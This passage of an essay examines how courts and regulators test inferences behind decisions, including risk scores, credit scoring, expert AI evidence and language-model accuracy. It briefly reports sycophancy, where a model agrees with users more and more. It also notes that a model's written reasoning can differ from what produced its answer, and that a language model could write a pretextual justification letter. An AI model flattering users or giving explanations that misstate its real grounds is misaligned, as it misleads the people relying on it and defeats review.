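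Smith proposes asking whether a mistake would need a special explanation. If Joe turns out to be the one customer who paid, no special explanation is needed, because someone had to be. But if an eyewitness says she saw Joe steal the television and he didn't, there must be an explanation, such as that she lied or hallucinated. Smith says evidence gives a conclusion "normic support" if, given that evidence, it would take more explaining for the conclusion to be false than for it to be true.

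Blome-Tillmann, in *Statistical Evidence, Normalcy, and the Gatecrasher Paradox*, offers a counterexample to Smith's proposal and argues that normic support does not resolve the paradox. Smith holds that a DNA match does not give normic support when police found the suspect by searching a database. Di Bello, in *Proof Paradoxes and Normic Support*, replies that if this is so, virtually no other evidence used at trials would give normic support either.

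Neither theory is a rule for AI, but sensitivity helps distinguish between systems with similar accuracy scores. If a patient's retina were healthy, her photograph would look different, and the retinopathy system would probably clear her. A fraud detector that relied only on age and postcode would flag both an honest claimant and a dishonest one who shared them. Robodebt had the same defect, because averaging a person's income gave the same fortnightly figure however unevenly they had earned it.

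Mukundan and colleagues accept forecasts about individuals that rest on other people's histories, but they want the institution to justify its choice of comparison group and let the person show how she differs from it. They add that interviews and work samples also need validation, so replacing a model with a manager does not remove that need. For the benefits agency, the argument about incentives supports treating a flag, like an averaged income, as a reason to ask for documents but not to impose a penalty.

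### Accuracy targets for language models

A language model's answer may run to several paragraphs, which makes it harder to classify as right or wrong. Li and colleagues think that regulators rely too heavily on accuracy. They describe an "accuracy paradox", in which efforts to make models more accurate can hide other harms or make them worse. They object to treating accuracy as sufficient, not to accuracy itself.

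People may check a model's answers less as it improves, so more mistakes can go uncaught even though the model makes fewer. Suppose a legal assistant makes ten mistakes in every 100 answers, and a careful user checks them all and catches nine, missing one. A better version makes only two mistakes, but the user now trusts it and stops checking, so both go uncaught. This would not happen if the new version made only one mistake in every 200 answers, because the user would then be better off even without checking.

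Li and colleagues also worry about answers that are "not inaccurate" but still mislead. Users have reported that ChatGPT recommended a nutrition programme, with a working link, during a conversation about sushi. An OpenAI engineer attributed such cases to hallucination, but a test of factual claims might miss them because the product's name and price could be correct. A model may also agree with a user more and more as a conversation goes on (sycophancy), which a test made up of single questions would miss.

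A medical summary can mislead without containing an obvious falsehood. For example, Mukundan and colleagues describe one that omits a test whose result is still pending, so that an open question looks settled. They cite a study of 100 emergency department visits in which GPT-4, now an old model, invented information in 42 per cent of its summaries and left out clinically relevant information in 47 per cent. The average potential harm was low. Checking each sentence against the patient's record would have missed the omissions, but the researchers found and counted them. Some of the failures that worry Li and colleagues therefore call for better tests of outputs rather than less reliance on testing.

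Testing the model alone can also overstate how much it helps people. Mukundan and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment by Bean and colleagues in which 1,298 people worked through medical scenarios. Those with a language model identified the relevant conditions less accurately than those who used their usual sources, although the models had done well by themselves. Some users left out important details, and the models misunderstood others. Li and colleagues point out that Article 15's accuracy duty covers only high-risk systems, so it usually does not protect someone who asks a general-purpose chatbot about a symptom.

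## Legal tests of whether a conclusion follows from the evidence

Courts were judging inferences long before anyone automated them. When someone challenges a public body's decision, a judge may have to decide whether the official's conclusion followed from the file. A judge may also have to decide whether an expert witness's opinion follows from the studies behind it. Judges can often do both without knowing the right answer, so their tests might also work for forecasts that nobody can verify.

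### Wednesbury unreasonableness

The best-known English test comes from the Court of Appeal's *Associated Provincial Picture Houses Ltd v Wednesbury Corporation* (1947). The council in Wednesbury let a cinema open on Sundays on condition that it admitted no children under 15, even with an adult. The owners argued that the condition was unreasonable.

Lord Greene, who gave the judgment, rejected their appeal. He said that an authority must consider everything the law requires it to consider and ignore anything irrelevant. If it does both, a court can intervene only when the decision is "so unreasonable that no reasonable authority could ever have come to it". Proving that would take "something overwhelming". He repeated another judge's example of a teacher dismissed for having red hair, and said the dismissal was both absurd and based on something irrelevant.

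Most of this test concerns what goes into a decision. A benefits officer would fail it if she ignored payslips that the law told her to consider, or if she took the claimant's hair colour into account. But an officer who considered the right documents and drew a doubtful conclusion from them would probably pass. Lord Greene justified this restraint by saying that sincere people disagree about whether to admit children to cinemas on Sundays, and that Parliament had left the choice to the council. This reasoning is much weaker when the question is whether a claimant had undeclared earnings, because the answer does not depend on anyone's policy preferences.

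English judges have since looked more closely at reasoning. In *R (Law Society) v Lord Chancellor* (2018), the High Court said that a decision can be irrational either because the result is outside the reasonable range or because the reasoning has a demonstrable flaw, such as a lack of evidence for an important step or a serious logical or methodological error. The court set aside a cut in defence lawyers' fees after finding serious flaws in the government's statistical analysis.

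### Vavilov and the chain of reasoning

Canada has gone furthest in reviewing the reasoning itself. Alexander Vavilov was born in Toronto to two Russian spies living there under false names. Canada normally gives citizenship to anyone born there, except children of diplomats and of other representatives or employees of a foreign government. In 2014 an official cancelled Vavilov's citizenship certificate on the ground that his parents had been employees of a foreign government.

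For the purposes of the case, nobody disputed that the parents were spies. The problem was the official's inference from that fact. A neighbouring clause in the statute suggested that the exception was meant for people with diplomatic immunity, which undercover agents do not have. The official had not addressed that clause, or the treaties and court decisions that supported the same reading. In *Vavilov* (2019), the Supreme Court of Canada held that the decision was unreasonable, and Vavilov kept his citizenship.

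The judges used the case to restate the law. According to Torys' *SCC re-rewrites the standard of review* (2019), a law firm's summary, they rejected the approach in which a court does its own analysis and works out a range of acceptable outcomes. A court must start from the official's reasons, then consider whether they form an "internally coherent and rational chain of analysis" and whether the facts and the law justify the decision.

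The judgment gives examples of both kinds of failure. Reasons are incoherent if they depend on circular reasoning, a false dilemma or an unfounded generalisation. They fail on the facts if the official fundamentally misunderstood the evidence or did not account for it. A court may not supply better reasons for a badly reasoned decision, even if it thinks the result was acceptable. But the challenger must show a serious flaw, not a minor slip. The Supreme Court of Canada's *Case in Brief* (2019) records that seven judges set out this approach, while the other two wanted courts to defer more to officials.

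The Supreme Court has continued to apply this test strictly. Mondaq's *Don't Just Do It—Justify It* describes a later case in which Ms Pepa's visa expired before officials ordered her removal. An appeal body ruled that she had therefore lost her right to appeal, and two lower courts found that ruling reasonable. The Supreme Court set the ruling aside by seven votes to two for lack of justification.

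Robodebt-style income averaging would be an obvious target for this sort of review, because its assumption of steady earnings is an unfounded generalisation. A neural network's score is harder to review. Under *Vavilov*, a court reviewing a decision made without reasons must look at the rest of the record to understand it, and the judges acknowledged that the analysis would then tend to focus on the outcome. An agency that gave only a score might therefore face less scrutiny of its reasoning than one that explained itself badly, unless the law required reasons.

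### The reasons an American agency gives

American courts can set aside a federal agency's action if it is "arbitrary" or "capricious". The leading case, *State Farm* (1983), concerned car safety. In 1977 the government had ordered manufacturers to fit either airbags or seat belts that close automatically, and it expected airbags in about 60 per cent of new cars. By 1981 the manufacturers planned to put automatic belts in nearly all of them, most of which drivers could easily detach. The safety agency concluded that many people would detach the belts and that the rule might achieve little, so it cancelled the rule.

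The Supreme Court held that an agency must examine the relevant data and show a "rational connection between the facts found and the choice made". The safety agency had failed to do so. It had not considered requiring airbags, the obvious alternative if automatic belts might not work. It had also inferred that few people would use detachable automatic belts because few bothered to fasten ordinary ones. This overlooked the fact that an automatic belt stays in use unless someone detaches it, so the laziness that keeps people from fastening ordinary belts would make them more likely to use automatic ones.

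The data on the low use of ordinary belts were accurate but did not settle the matter, and this was clear without knowing how many people would wear the new belts. The agency could still cancel the rule if it found better grounds.

In *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* (1943), the Supreme Court held that courts must judge an agency's order on the grounds the agency relied on when it made the order. Managers of a utility company had bought its shares while the company was reorganising. The Securities and Exchange Commission refused to let them convert those shares on the same terms as other owners, citing earlier court decisions about the duties of managers. The Court found that those decisions did not support the order. The Commission's lawyers also defended the order by appealing to the Commission's experience of such reorganisations, but the Court refused to consider this because the Commission had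 not relied on it. The Commission reconsidered, reached the same result based on its experience, and won when the case returned to the Court in 1947.

For someone who cares only about correct results, those four years were wasted, but the rule prevents an agency from acting first and leaving its lawyers to find an explanation. If a benefits agency stopped a payment because a model had flagged the claim, it could not defend itself in court by pointing to a missing payslip that no one had noticed at the time, and it would have to make the decision again.

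In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Court also examined whether an official's stated reason was his real one. The commerce secretary had decided to add a question about citizenship to the 2020 census, and said that the Justice Department needed the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act. By five votes to four, the Court held that the evidence before him could reasonably support his choice. But a different majority of five sent the decision back. Chief Justice Roberts, who was in both majorities, concluded that the stated reason appeared to be "contrived", because internal records showed that the secretary had wanted the question from about the time he took office and that his staff had looked for another department to request it.

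An explanation can be coherent and fit the evidence but still be unacceptable because it is not why the official acted. The Court could discover that the stated reason was not the real one only because it had emails and other records of earlier events. American judges rarely look for such material, and normally accept an official's stated reasons unless there is strong evidence of bad faith.

### Expert opinions and Rule 702

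Federal Rule of Evidence 702 governs expert witnesses in American federal courts. It breaks the expert's inference into parts more clearly than any of the tests for officials. As well as being helpful to the judge or jury, the opinion must:

- rest on sufficient facts or data;
- come from reliable principles and methods;
- reflect a reliable application of those methods to the facts of the case.

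Suppose an expert testifies that a suspect's face matches one in a security video. A single blurred frame might be insufficient data. If nobody had tested the matching software, the method would be unproven. A good method can also be badly applied. Software that wrongly matches one innocent face in 10,000 may be reliable for checking one person whom the police already suspected for other reasons. But if the police searched a database of a million innocent people, they should expect about 100 false matches, so a match would be poor evidence by itself.

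The party that calls the expert has to establish that these requirements are met, whereas in *Vavilov* the person challenging the decision has to show the flaw. The judges who draft the federal evidence rules strengthened the party's burden in 2023. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) explains that many courts had been treating the requirements as matters for the jury to weigh. Under the amended rule, the party must satisfy the judge that each requirement is more likely than not met.

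*General Electric Co. v. Joiner* (1997) involved real data and a conclusion that went too far. Robert Joiner, an electrician who had smoked for about eight years, developed lung cancer at 37. He had worked with transformer fluid, some of which was contaminated with toxic chemicals called PCBs, and his experts were prepared to testify that PCBs had helped cause the cancer.

Joiner's experts cited experiments in which infant mice developed tumours after researchers injected them with huge doses of PCBs. Joiner was an adult with much lower exposure and a different kind of cancer. The experts also cited four studies of people. In one, former workers at an Italian plant had more lung cancer than expected, but the researchers would not say that PCBs were the cause. A second study found an increase too small to rule out chance. A third concerned mineral oil and did not mention PCBs. The people in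 the fourth had also been exposed to other possible carcinogens.

The Supreme Court upheld the trial judge's decision to exclude the testimony. Joiner had argued that a judge should examine only an expert's method and leave the conclusion to the jury. The Court replied that method and conclusion are not entirely separate, and that a judge may find "too great an analytical gap between the data and the opinion", which the expert's own assurance cannot fill.

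Even a good study may not support a conclusion about one person. Suppose lung cancer develops in 15 of every 10,000 exposed workers and 10 of every 10,000 similar workers without the exposure. The relative risk, R, is 1.5. If the exposure explains the difference, it accounts for 5 of the 15 cases, or in general for a share of

(R − 1) / R.

That share is one third, so without other evidence it is more likely than not that something else caused any particular worker's cancer. The share exceeds one half only when R is greater than 2. For this reason, a federal appeals court in 1995 required parents who blamed a morning-sickness drug for their children's birth defects to show that the drug more than doubled the risk. The formula can understate the effect if the exposure also brings forward cancers that would have developed later. Even perfectly accurate data may therefore show too small an increase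 in risk to support, on their own, the "more likely than not" conclusion that a civil court needs.

### The stalled Rule 707

Rule 702 applies when an expert relies on an AI system, but it may not cover an example given by Judge Furman, who chairs the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules. In the example, a witness who knows nothing about facial recognition presses a button and tells the jury what the program returned. The witness gives no expert opinion, although the program's output is very similar to one.

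The committee proposed Rule 707 to close that gap and published it for comment in August 2025. The rule would hold a machine's output to the standards of Rule 702 if the same output would count as expert testimony from a person. The committee held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments (Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, *Meeting Agenda*, 2026). Many commenters thought the term "machine-generated" was far too broad. In testimony circulated for the January hearing, one witness objected that judges would have to translate a vocabulary designed for human experts into one for models and algorithms (Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, 2026). *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* (Williams, 2026) reports that the Justice Department thought Rule 702 already covered AI evidence and that the new rule dealt with speculative future needs.

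In May 2026 the committee redrafted the rule to cover only artificial intelligence. A party would ordinarily have to bring an expert to explain how the system reliably produced its output, though a judge could accept other proof in exceptional circumstances. The draft's explanatory note lists factors for judges to consider, including whether the training data represent the relevant population, whether anyone has tested the system in similar circumstances, and whether independent evaluators can access it.

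Under the note, when nobody can explain how a system works, a judge should usually find that the party has not shown the system's method to be reliable. The party may overcome this if an expert describes how the developers trained the system and validation studies show a low error rate. This is close to Durán's position on opaque systems. But a low error rate is mainly evidence about the method. The party would still have to show that the method was reliably applied to the case, since a program that does well on passport photographs may do badly on a dark video.

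Rule 707 is not in force, and it may never be. The committee decided in May not to seek comments on the new draft until it had heard from technical experts. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was then more than three years from taking effect. In September the U.S. Courts (2026) listed the rule as still under consideration. The committee met again in Boston on 15 October (Brinsa, *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription*, 2026). Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the AI project.

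The law professor Jeffrey Bellin would instead fill the gap by extending the definition of hearsay to statements by AI. The hearsay rule generally stops witnesses from repeating what another person told them. In the abstract of his forthcoming article, reproduced in Solum (2026), *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem*, Bellin points out that no rule squarely stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the culprit. The committee considered the hearsay rule a poor fit because its usual remedy is to cross-examine the person who made the statement, and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. Bellin answers that hearsay law already has a detailed framework for deciding which statements to admit anyway. His proposal would stop the officer's testimony, but Rule 707 would more directly require someone to examine how the machine reached its answer.

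### Reasonable care and reasonable inference

Negligence law also uses the word "reasonable", but applies it to conduct. A person who sues for negligence generally has to show that someone owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and thereby caused them harm. The American judge Learned Hand expressed the second element as a formula in 1947. Failing to take a precaution is careless if

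B < P × L,

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of harm without it, and L the size of the loss.

Suppose the developer of a chest X-ray system could test it at a third hospital for €20,000. Without the test, there is a 1 per cent chance that an undetected shortcut will cause €5 million of harm. The expected loss is €50,000, so on Hand's formula the developer should pay for the test. (This assumes that the test would catch the shortcut.)

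If the developer runs the test and several others, finds nothing wrong and warns hospitals about the system's limits, it has probably taken reasonable care. The system might still diagnose pneumonia in a particular patient because of a mark left by one hospital's scanner. That inference would be unreasonable, but the patient might have no claim against the developer. Conversely, a careless developer that tests nothing may, by luck, produce a model that uses the right features and makes sound inferences.

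*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) shows that a negligence case may reveal little about the inference behind a chatbot's answer. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, the airline's chatbot told him that he could buy a ticket and apply for the bereavement discount afterwards. The chatbot linked to a page explaining that the airline's policy did not allow this. Air Canada refused the refund and suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions.

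A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected that argument, found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to ensure that the chatbot was accurate, and awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages. The tribunal did not need to find out why the chatbot gave the wrong answer, and the airline had offered no evidence about how the chatbot worked. Deciding the case without that explanation was sensible in a dispute over an airfare, where anyone could look up the policy, but the same approach would be much less useful in a dispute over a forecast of default.

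### Two decisions involving software

Canada's Federal Court applied *Vavilov* to a software-assisted decision in *Haghshenas v. Canada* (2023). An immigration officer had refused a work permit to an Iranian man who wanted to start a business in Canada. The applicant objected to the immigration department's use of Chinook, a tool that gathers information from applications to help officers process them faster. The department says Chinook does not use AI. Justice Brown accepted that AI had helped assemble the material but held that this was irrelevant because an officer had made the decision. He reviewed the officer's reasons in the usual way and upheld the refusal.

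This follows from a test that starts with the official's reasons, and there was no evidence that the software had decided anything. But the approach could miss a great deal in another case. If a model sorts applications into promising and doubtful ones, officers may look harder for problems in the doubtful ones and find more of them. Each refusal could then have a coherent explanation supported by the file, without the court ever reviewing the inference that marked the application as doubtful.

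In *Matter of Weber* (2024), a judge in Saratoga County, New York, examined the system's output more directly. An expert witness in a dispute over a family trust had used Microsoft's Copilot to check his damages calculation. He could not remember what he had typed or say which sources Copilot had used. Using three court computers, the judge asked Copilot about the growth of a $250,000 investment and got three different answers, ranging from about $948,000 to $951,000.

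A difference of 0.3 per cent would rarely matter in a damages claim. The judge was more troubled that no one could explain how Copilot had produced its figures or show that experts in the field accepted such a method, as New York's rules require. He held that lawyers must disclose AI-generated evidence in advance so that the court can hold a hearing on whether to admit it. The expert would have had similar difficulty under Rule 702, because he did not know what he had asked Copilot and so could not show that he had applied a reliable method to the facts.

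### Whether a model has reasons to review

In *Transparency and Algorithmic Governance* (2019), Cary Coglianese and David Lehr argue that American administrative law can cope with machine learning. They say an agency can give adequate reasons for relying on a model without explaining how the model works internally. It can state what it designed the model to achieve, describe the data and the method, and show that the model performs well in tests. A court could then look for a rational connection between this evidence and the decision to use the model. They add that judges already defer to agencies on technical questions.

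This test works best when an agency adopts a system for general use. A judge could ask the hospitals that chose patients by predicted spending why spending was a fair measure of illness, much as the Court in *State Farm* asked why people's use of ordinary seat belts was evidence of how they would use automatic ones. The test works less well for a decision about one person, because test results may justify a benefits agency's use of its fraud detector without showing why a particular claimant's file suggests fraud.

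Kiel Brennan-Marquez's "Plausible Cause" (2017) argues that explaining why the evidence supports a conclusion is indispensable in at least one setting, police searches. American police generally need probable cause before they search a house, and they must be able to tell a judge why the facts they observed point to a crime. Brennan-Marquez observes that explanation and accuracy used to go together, because courts demanded explanations to make sure that police searched roughly the right houses. A powerful model can predict accurately without explaining anything. If judges demand explanations only to reduce errors, an accurate model could replace those explanations. He thinks that judges also have other aims, including holding officials to account for their use of power, and that a model can be only a partial substitute.

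In *Rulemaking and Inscrutable Automated Decision Tools* (2019), Katherine Strandburg argues that explanations also help the officials who make rules to notice when a rule is working badly and improve it. If the criteria are in a model that nobody understands, the officials lose this feedback.

Some courts have doubted whether a computer's output is a decision. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), an Australian taxpayer received a computer-generated letter that appeared to waive most of the interest on his tax debt. Two of the three judges held that the letter did not bind the tax office, because a decision required a mental process of reaching a conclusion and no official had gone through one. The third judge warned that the law would have to adapt as agencies automated more decisions.

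Courts usually don't know what went on in an official's mind, so they hold the official to the reasons on paper. They can hold an agency that uses a model to the agency's written reasons in the same way, which weakens the objection that a model has no reasons. But someone at the agency must have reasons to give. An official who can say only that the score was high has not explained why this claimant's circumstances justify stopping her payments.

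Language models can easily supply the missing text. An agency could refuse a claim because of a fraud score, then have a language model write a letter citing a real gap in the claimant's payslips. The letter might be coherent and accurate enough to survive review under *Vavilov*, even though the gap had nothing to do with the refusal. A model's written reasoning can likewise differ from what produced its answer. In the census case, the Court rejected the official explanation because the emails predated it. A claimant would need the agency's logs to show that the score came before the letter.

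## Explaining and validating scores about people

When an official bases a decision about someone on a score, that person may want to know how the software calculated it. She may also want to know whether anyone has validated it by showing that such scores predict what they should for people like her. Two cases about criminal risk tools show that a full answer to one question may leave the other open.

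### COMPAS in Wisconsin

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors believed he had also driven the car during a shooting, which he denied. Before sentencing, the judge received a report that included scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates how likely someone is to reoffend. COMPAS rated Loomis high on all three of its risk scales. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's record on supervision and the risk scores. He imposed six years in prison and five years of supervision.

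In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), Loomis told the state's Supreme Court that he had a right to a sentence based on accurate information. He could not tell whether his COMPAS scores were accurate, because the developer, Northpointe, treated how it weighted the answers as a trade secret. His report did list 21 questions with their answers, including that police had arrested him 12 times.

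One hypothetical tool gives half a point for each arrest and one point for being under 25, and another gives a tenth of a point for each arrest and six points for being under 25. A 40-year-old with 12 arrests scores 6 on the first tool and 1.2 on the second. He can confirm his age and arrests without learning why he got a high score from the first tool or whether he deserved it.

The court held that Loomis had enough opportunity to respond, since he could check the answers and argue that other information contradicted the scores. It added that he and the judge had received the same copy of the assessment. This made them equally informed, but only because neither knew how COMPAS weighed the answers. An expert witness had pointed out that the judge did not know whether COMPAS was comparing Loomis with people from Wisconsin, New York or California.

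The evidence on COMPAS's accuracy was mixed. A New York study found it satisfactory. In 2007, reviewers in California found no sound evidence that COMPAS predicted reoffending among the state's prisoners. A 2010 study there found that its general scale met the conventional standard but its violence scale did not. Wisconsin had not completed a study of its own. The news organisation ProPublica analysed scores from a Florida county and found that COMPAS was far more likely to wrongly rate defendants as higher risk if they were black than if they were white. Northpointe disputed this finding.

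The court let judges keep using COMPAS, within limits. They may not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, or as the deciding factor in whether someone can live safely under supervision in the community. They must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Reports with COMPAS scores must carry written warnings about the secret weights, the lack of a Wisconsin study and the concerns about race. The warnings must also state that the scores describe groups and that Northpointe did not develop COMPAS for sentencing. The state's corrections department gave an example of the problem with group data. A young, unemployed offender who was first arrested early in life and has failed on supervision will get a medium or high violence score even if he has never committed a violent offence.

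The Supreme Court upheld Loomis's sentence. The trial judge had said he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS, and the court accepted that he had given the scores little or no weight.

Requiring independent reasons protects defendants from being sentenced on a score alone, but it does not require anyone to test the score. A judge who has sufficient other reasons does not need the score, and if the score did change the judge's mind, stating those reasons may hide its influence. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the outcome, would have required judges to explain the tool's strengths, weaknesses and relevance on the record. She also objected that her colleagues had refused to accept a brief from Northpointe, although they had repeatedly asked the lawyers how COMPAS worked and received few answers.

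### Assessment tools in Canadian prisons

Jeffrey Ewert belongs to the Métis, one of Canada's Indigenous peoples, and is serving life sentences for murder and attempted murder. The prison service assessed him with psychological and statistical tools, including a checklist for psychopathy and others that estimate the risk of violent or sexual reoffending. It considered the results when it set his security level, refused him escorted leave and decided whether to recommend parole. The tools' developers had tested them mainly on non-Indigenous people.

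Ewert first complained in April 2000. The service acknowledged questions about the tools and said it would get an outside opinion, but it never did. In 2005 it closed his complaint because it was reviewing the tools. Ten years later, a trial judge found no evidence that it had ever completed the research.

Canadian law requires the prison service to take "all reasonable steps" to ensure that the information it uses about offenders is as accurate as possible. In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), the government argued that this duty only required good record-keeping, and that a risk score cannot be accurate or inaccurate, only better or worse at predicting.

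Seven of the nine Supreme Court judges disagreed. Justice Wagner wrote for them that the duty covered "any information" about an offender, and that a finding of high risk was information in the ordinary sense. He added that Parliament could easily have said so if it had meant only accurate recording. The government had also defended the tools as more objective than a clinician's impression because researchers could validate them scientifically. Wagner thought this strengthened the case for requiring the service to take steps to ensure their accuracy. For a risk score, he said, accuracy could mean relying on tests that predict strongly rather than poorly.

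Justices Rowe and Côté would have limited the duty to keeping accurate records. In their example, a prisoner scores in the 98th percentile on part of the psychopathy checklist and the service writes down the 89th. They would count that record as inaccurate, but not a correctly recorded score from a test that works badly for Indigenous people. The CJEU drew a similar line in *Nowak*, where it asked whether the examiner's comments recorded the examiner's view. Rowe thought prisoners should challenge the tools through the grievance procedure and then through judicial review of particular decisions.

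He also asked how valid a test must be to count as accurate, and whether the service would have to study Métis prisoners separately from other Indigenous prisoners, or women separately from men. These are hard questions about how much research is enough, but they are a weaker defence of doing none, especially as the service had already studied some other tools and stopped using them for Indigenous prisoners.

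For the Supreme Court majority, it was enough that the service had known of credible doubts about the tools since 2000 and had taken no action to confirm that the tools were valid, although research was feasible. Ewert did not have to prove that the tools gave wrong results, as the appeal court had required. He could hardly have done so from prison, and his own expert thought that some cultural bias was more likely than not but could not say whether it was tolerable or profound. Ewert's burden was much lighter than the one Häuselmann and Custers describe for rectification under the GDPR, where the person generally has to prove what the correct data would be.

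The missing research could have involved a comparison like this one. Suppose a tool rates 200 Indigenous and 200 other prisoners as high risk, and the service releases all of them. If 120 of the other prisoners reoffend but only 70 of the Indigenous prisoners do, the label corresponds to a 60 per cent risk in one group and a 35 per cent risk in the other. No prisoner could discover this from his own file, even if it set out every answer and weight. (A real study would be harder, because prisons keep many high-scoring people inside.)

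The court declared that the service had breached its duty. To keep using the tools, the service would at least have to research whether they worked differently for Indigenous prisoners, and it might then have to modify or abandon them. But the declaration did not overturn any decision about Ewert, who would have to challenge each one separately.

He lost his constitutional claims. To show that using the tools was arbitrary, he had to prove that it had no rational connection to the government's aim of predicting reoffending. A test with an unknown degree of bias might still help predict it. The accuracy duty therefore protected him more than the constitutional test of rationality did.

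Wisconsin's court responded to the lack of a local study by requiring a warning to judges, while Canada's court held that the lack of research breached the law. The rulings differ partly because the two men made different claims. Loomis argued that the constitution barred the use of COMPAS at sentencing, while Ewert could also rely on a statute that put the duty on the organisation using the tools.

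### When a credit score counts as a decision

European cases about scores have mostly concerned credit, and the main issue has been what explanation people are owed. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It allows such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Where the controller relies on a contract or consent, the person can at least ask for human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) also entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

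Credit agencies had an obvious way around these rules, because they sell scores and leave the decisions to lenders. After a lender refused a German woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA, a large credit agency, for the data it held on her. SCHUFA told her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but refused to say which factors it had used or how it weighed them. It pointed out that its customers made the decisions.

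In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called *SCHUFA*, the CJEU held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to enter into a contract. The referring German court had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. A narrower reading of Article 22 would also have left a gap, because SCHUFA could say it made no decision and the bank could say it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

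The judgment also gave some force to Recital 71's call for "appropriate mathematical or statistical procedures". The CJEU held that a national law authorising automated decisions under Article 22 must require the use of such procedures as one of its safeguards. This requirement comes closer to regulating the inference than a right of access does, though the CJEU did not say what makes a procedure appropriate.

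### The German rule on scoring methods

Germany already had a more specific rule. From 2010, section 28b of its Federal Data Protection Act applied to companies that used scores to decide on contracts. The data behind a score had to be demonstrably relevant to the behaviour it predicted, under a scientifically recognised mathematical and statistical method. In 2018, when the GDPR took effect, section 31 of a new Act replaced section 28b and kept this requirement almost unchanged. Neither section allowed a company to calculate a score from address data alone.

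Section 31 also limits which unpaid debts can count against someone's creditworthiness. The debts that can count include those that a court has confirmed or the debtor has acknowledged. An undisputed debt may also count if the debtor has received at least two written reminders and a warning about credit reporting.

The rule on methods applies to the step from data to prediction. A lender that scored applicants by star sign would break it, even if it recorded every birthday correctly. But several conflicting scores could comply. In the earlier example, three calibrated models gave the woman from a town risks of 10, 14 and 30 per cent. A statistician could show that the data behind all three figures were relevant, and the German rule would not determine which one the lender should use. Its limit on address data is also narrow, since a company could comply by adding one minor factor to a score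 that depended almost entirely on where people lived.

People could not easily check whether the methods companies used to score them met the standard. In 2014, Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that SCHUFA did not have to tell a woman how it weighed her data or which comparison groups it used.

The future of section 31 has been uncertain since *SCHUFA*. The German court seriously doubted that section 31 was compatible with Article 22, because it regulates the use of a score but not its creation. The CJEU left that court to decide whether German law gave SCHUFA a valid exception, according to the law firm Michalsons. In 2024 the German government proposed replacing section 31 with a more detailed section 37a, but parliament did not pass the bill before its term ended in 2025.

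### The refused phone contract

In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found that she could not afford it. She complained, and the data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic of the assessment. The agency had told her only that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". It went to court, claiming that any further explanation was protected as a trade secret.

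The agency lost that case in 2019 but gave her no more information. The city of Vienna refused to enforce the ruling because it thought she had received enough, so she went to court again. The information she had received, including a score, showed very good credit standing, but the assessment used to turn her down had treated her as a poor risk.

Such a mismatch can expose a false explanation. Suppose an agency rates a customer on four factors out of 100, gives her 80, 85, 85 and 90, and says that it weighs them equally. Her score should be the average, 85. If the phone company received a score of 30, the stated method cannot have produced it. Different weights would not explain it either, because no weighted average of those four numbers can be below 80. The agency must have used other data or another method.

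In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU held that the customer had a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. It said the right was mainly meant to let people contest automated decisions, which they cannot do effectively without understanding the reasons for them. If the Austrian court found that the two results differed, the agency would have to explain how it reached the one that led to the refusal.

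The agency could not meet this duty by sending her a complex mathematical formula or a detailed account of every step, because neither would be concise and intelligible enough. It also could not use the system's complexity as an excuse. The CJEU suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. For example, a lender could tell an applicant that it would have approved her loan if she had earned €2,200 a month instead of €1,900.

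The CJEU held that a company claiming a trade secret must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. Austria could not keep its rule that generally denied access whenever disclosure would compromise a trade secret. The same procedure applies to other people's data. An expert in the Austrian case had proposed disclosing other scores that the agency had calculated by the same rule over about a year, so that the customer could check whether the agency's explanation was true. Under the judgment, an authority or court could examine such a list without necessarily showing it to her.

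This gives people much more than Loomis received. German courts have begun to require similar detail. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports that a court in Wiesbaden ordered SCHUFA to give an individual explanation of the factors behind a score of 85.96 per cent.

### Statistics that belong to nobody

In another Austrian case, a man argued that the general statistics a credit agency had used to score him were his personal data, because the agency had selected them by his age and place of residence. A lower court agreed in November 2025 and ordered the agency to disclose them.

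Austria's Supreme Administrative Court reversed that part of the ruling on 11 June 2026, according to PPC Land. It accepted that a score is personal data, as is any other probability a company assigns to a particular person. But it held that general economic statistics do not become personal data just because an agency uses them to calculate someone's score. The lower court had relied on earlier cases about estimates of people's political leanings, but those estimates were personal data because a company had attached them to named individuals.

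Suppose an agency assumes that 12 per cent of people in their twenties in a district default, and rates a 26-year-old there accordingly. His age, address and score are personal data, but on the court's reasoning the 12 per cent figure is not. It seems, then, that he could not use Article 16, which covers only personal data, to correct that figure, even if the true rate were 6 per cent. The result resembles *YS and M and S*, where asylum seekers could correct the facts about themselves but not the legal analysis.

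The Austrian court did not decide whether the agency had to disclose the statistics as part of the logic of an automated decision under Article 15(1)(h), because that question was in separate proceedings. After *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the man has a reasonable argument that the agency must at least explain the part the statistics played. If the explanation left out the 12 per cent figure, he could not see the most doubtful step in the inference.

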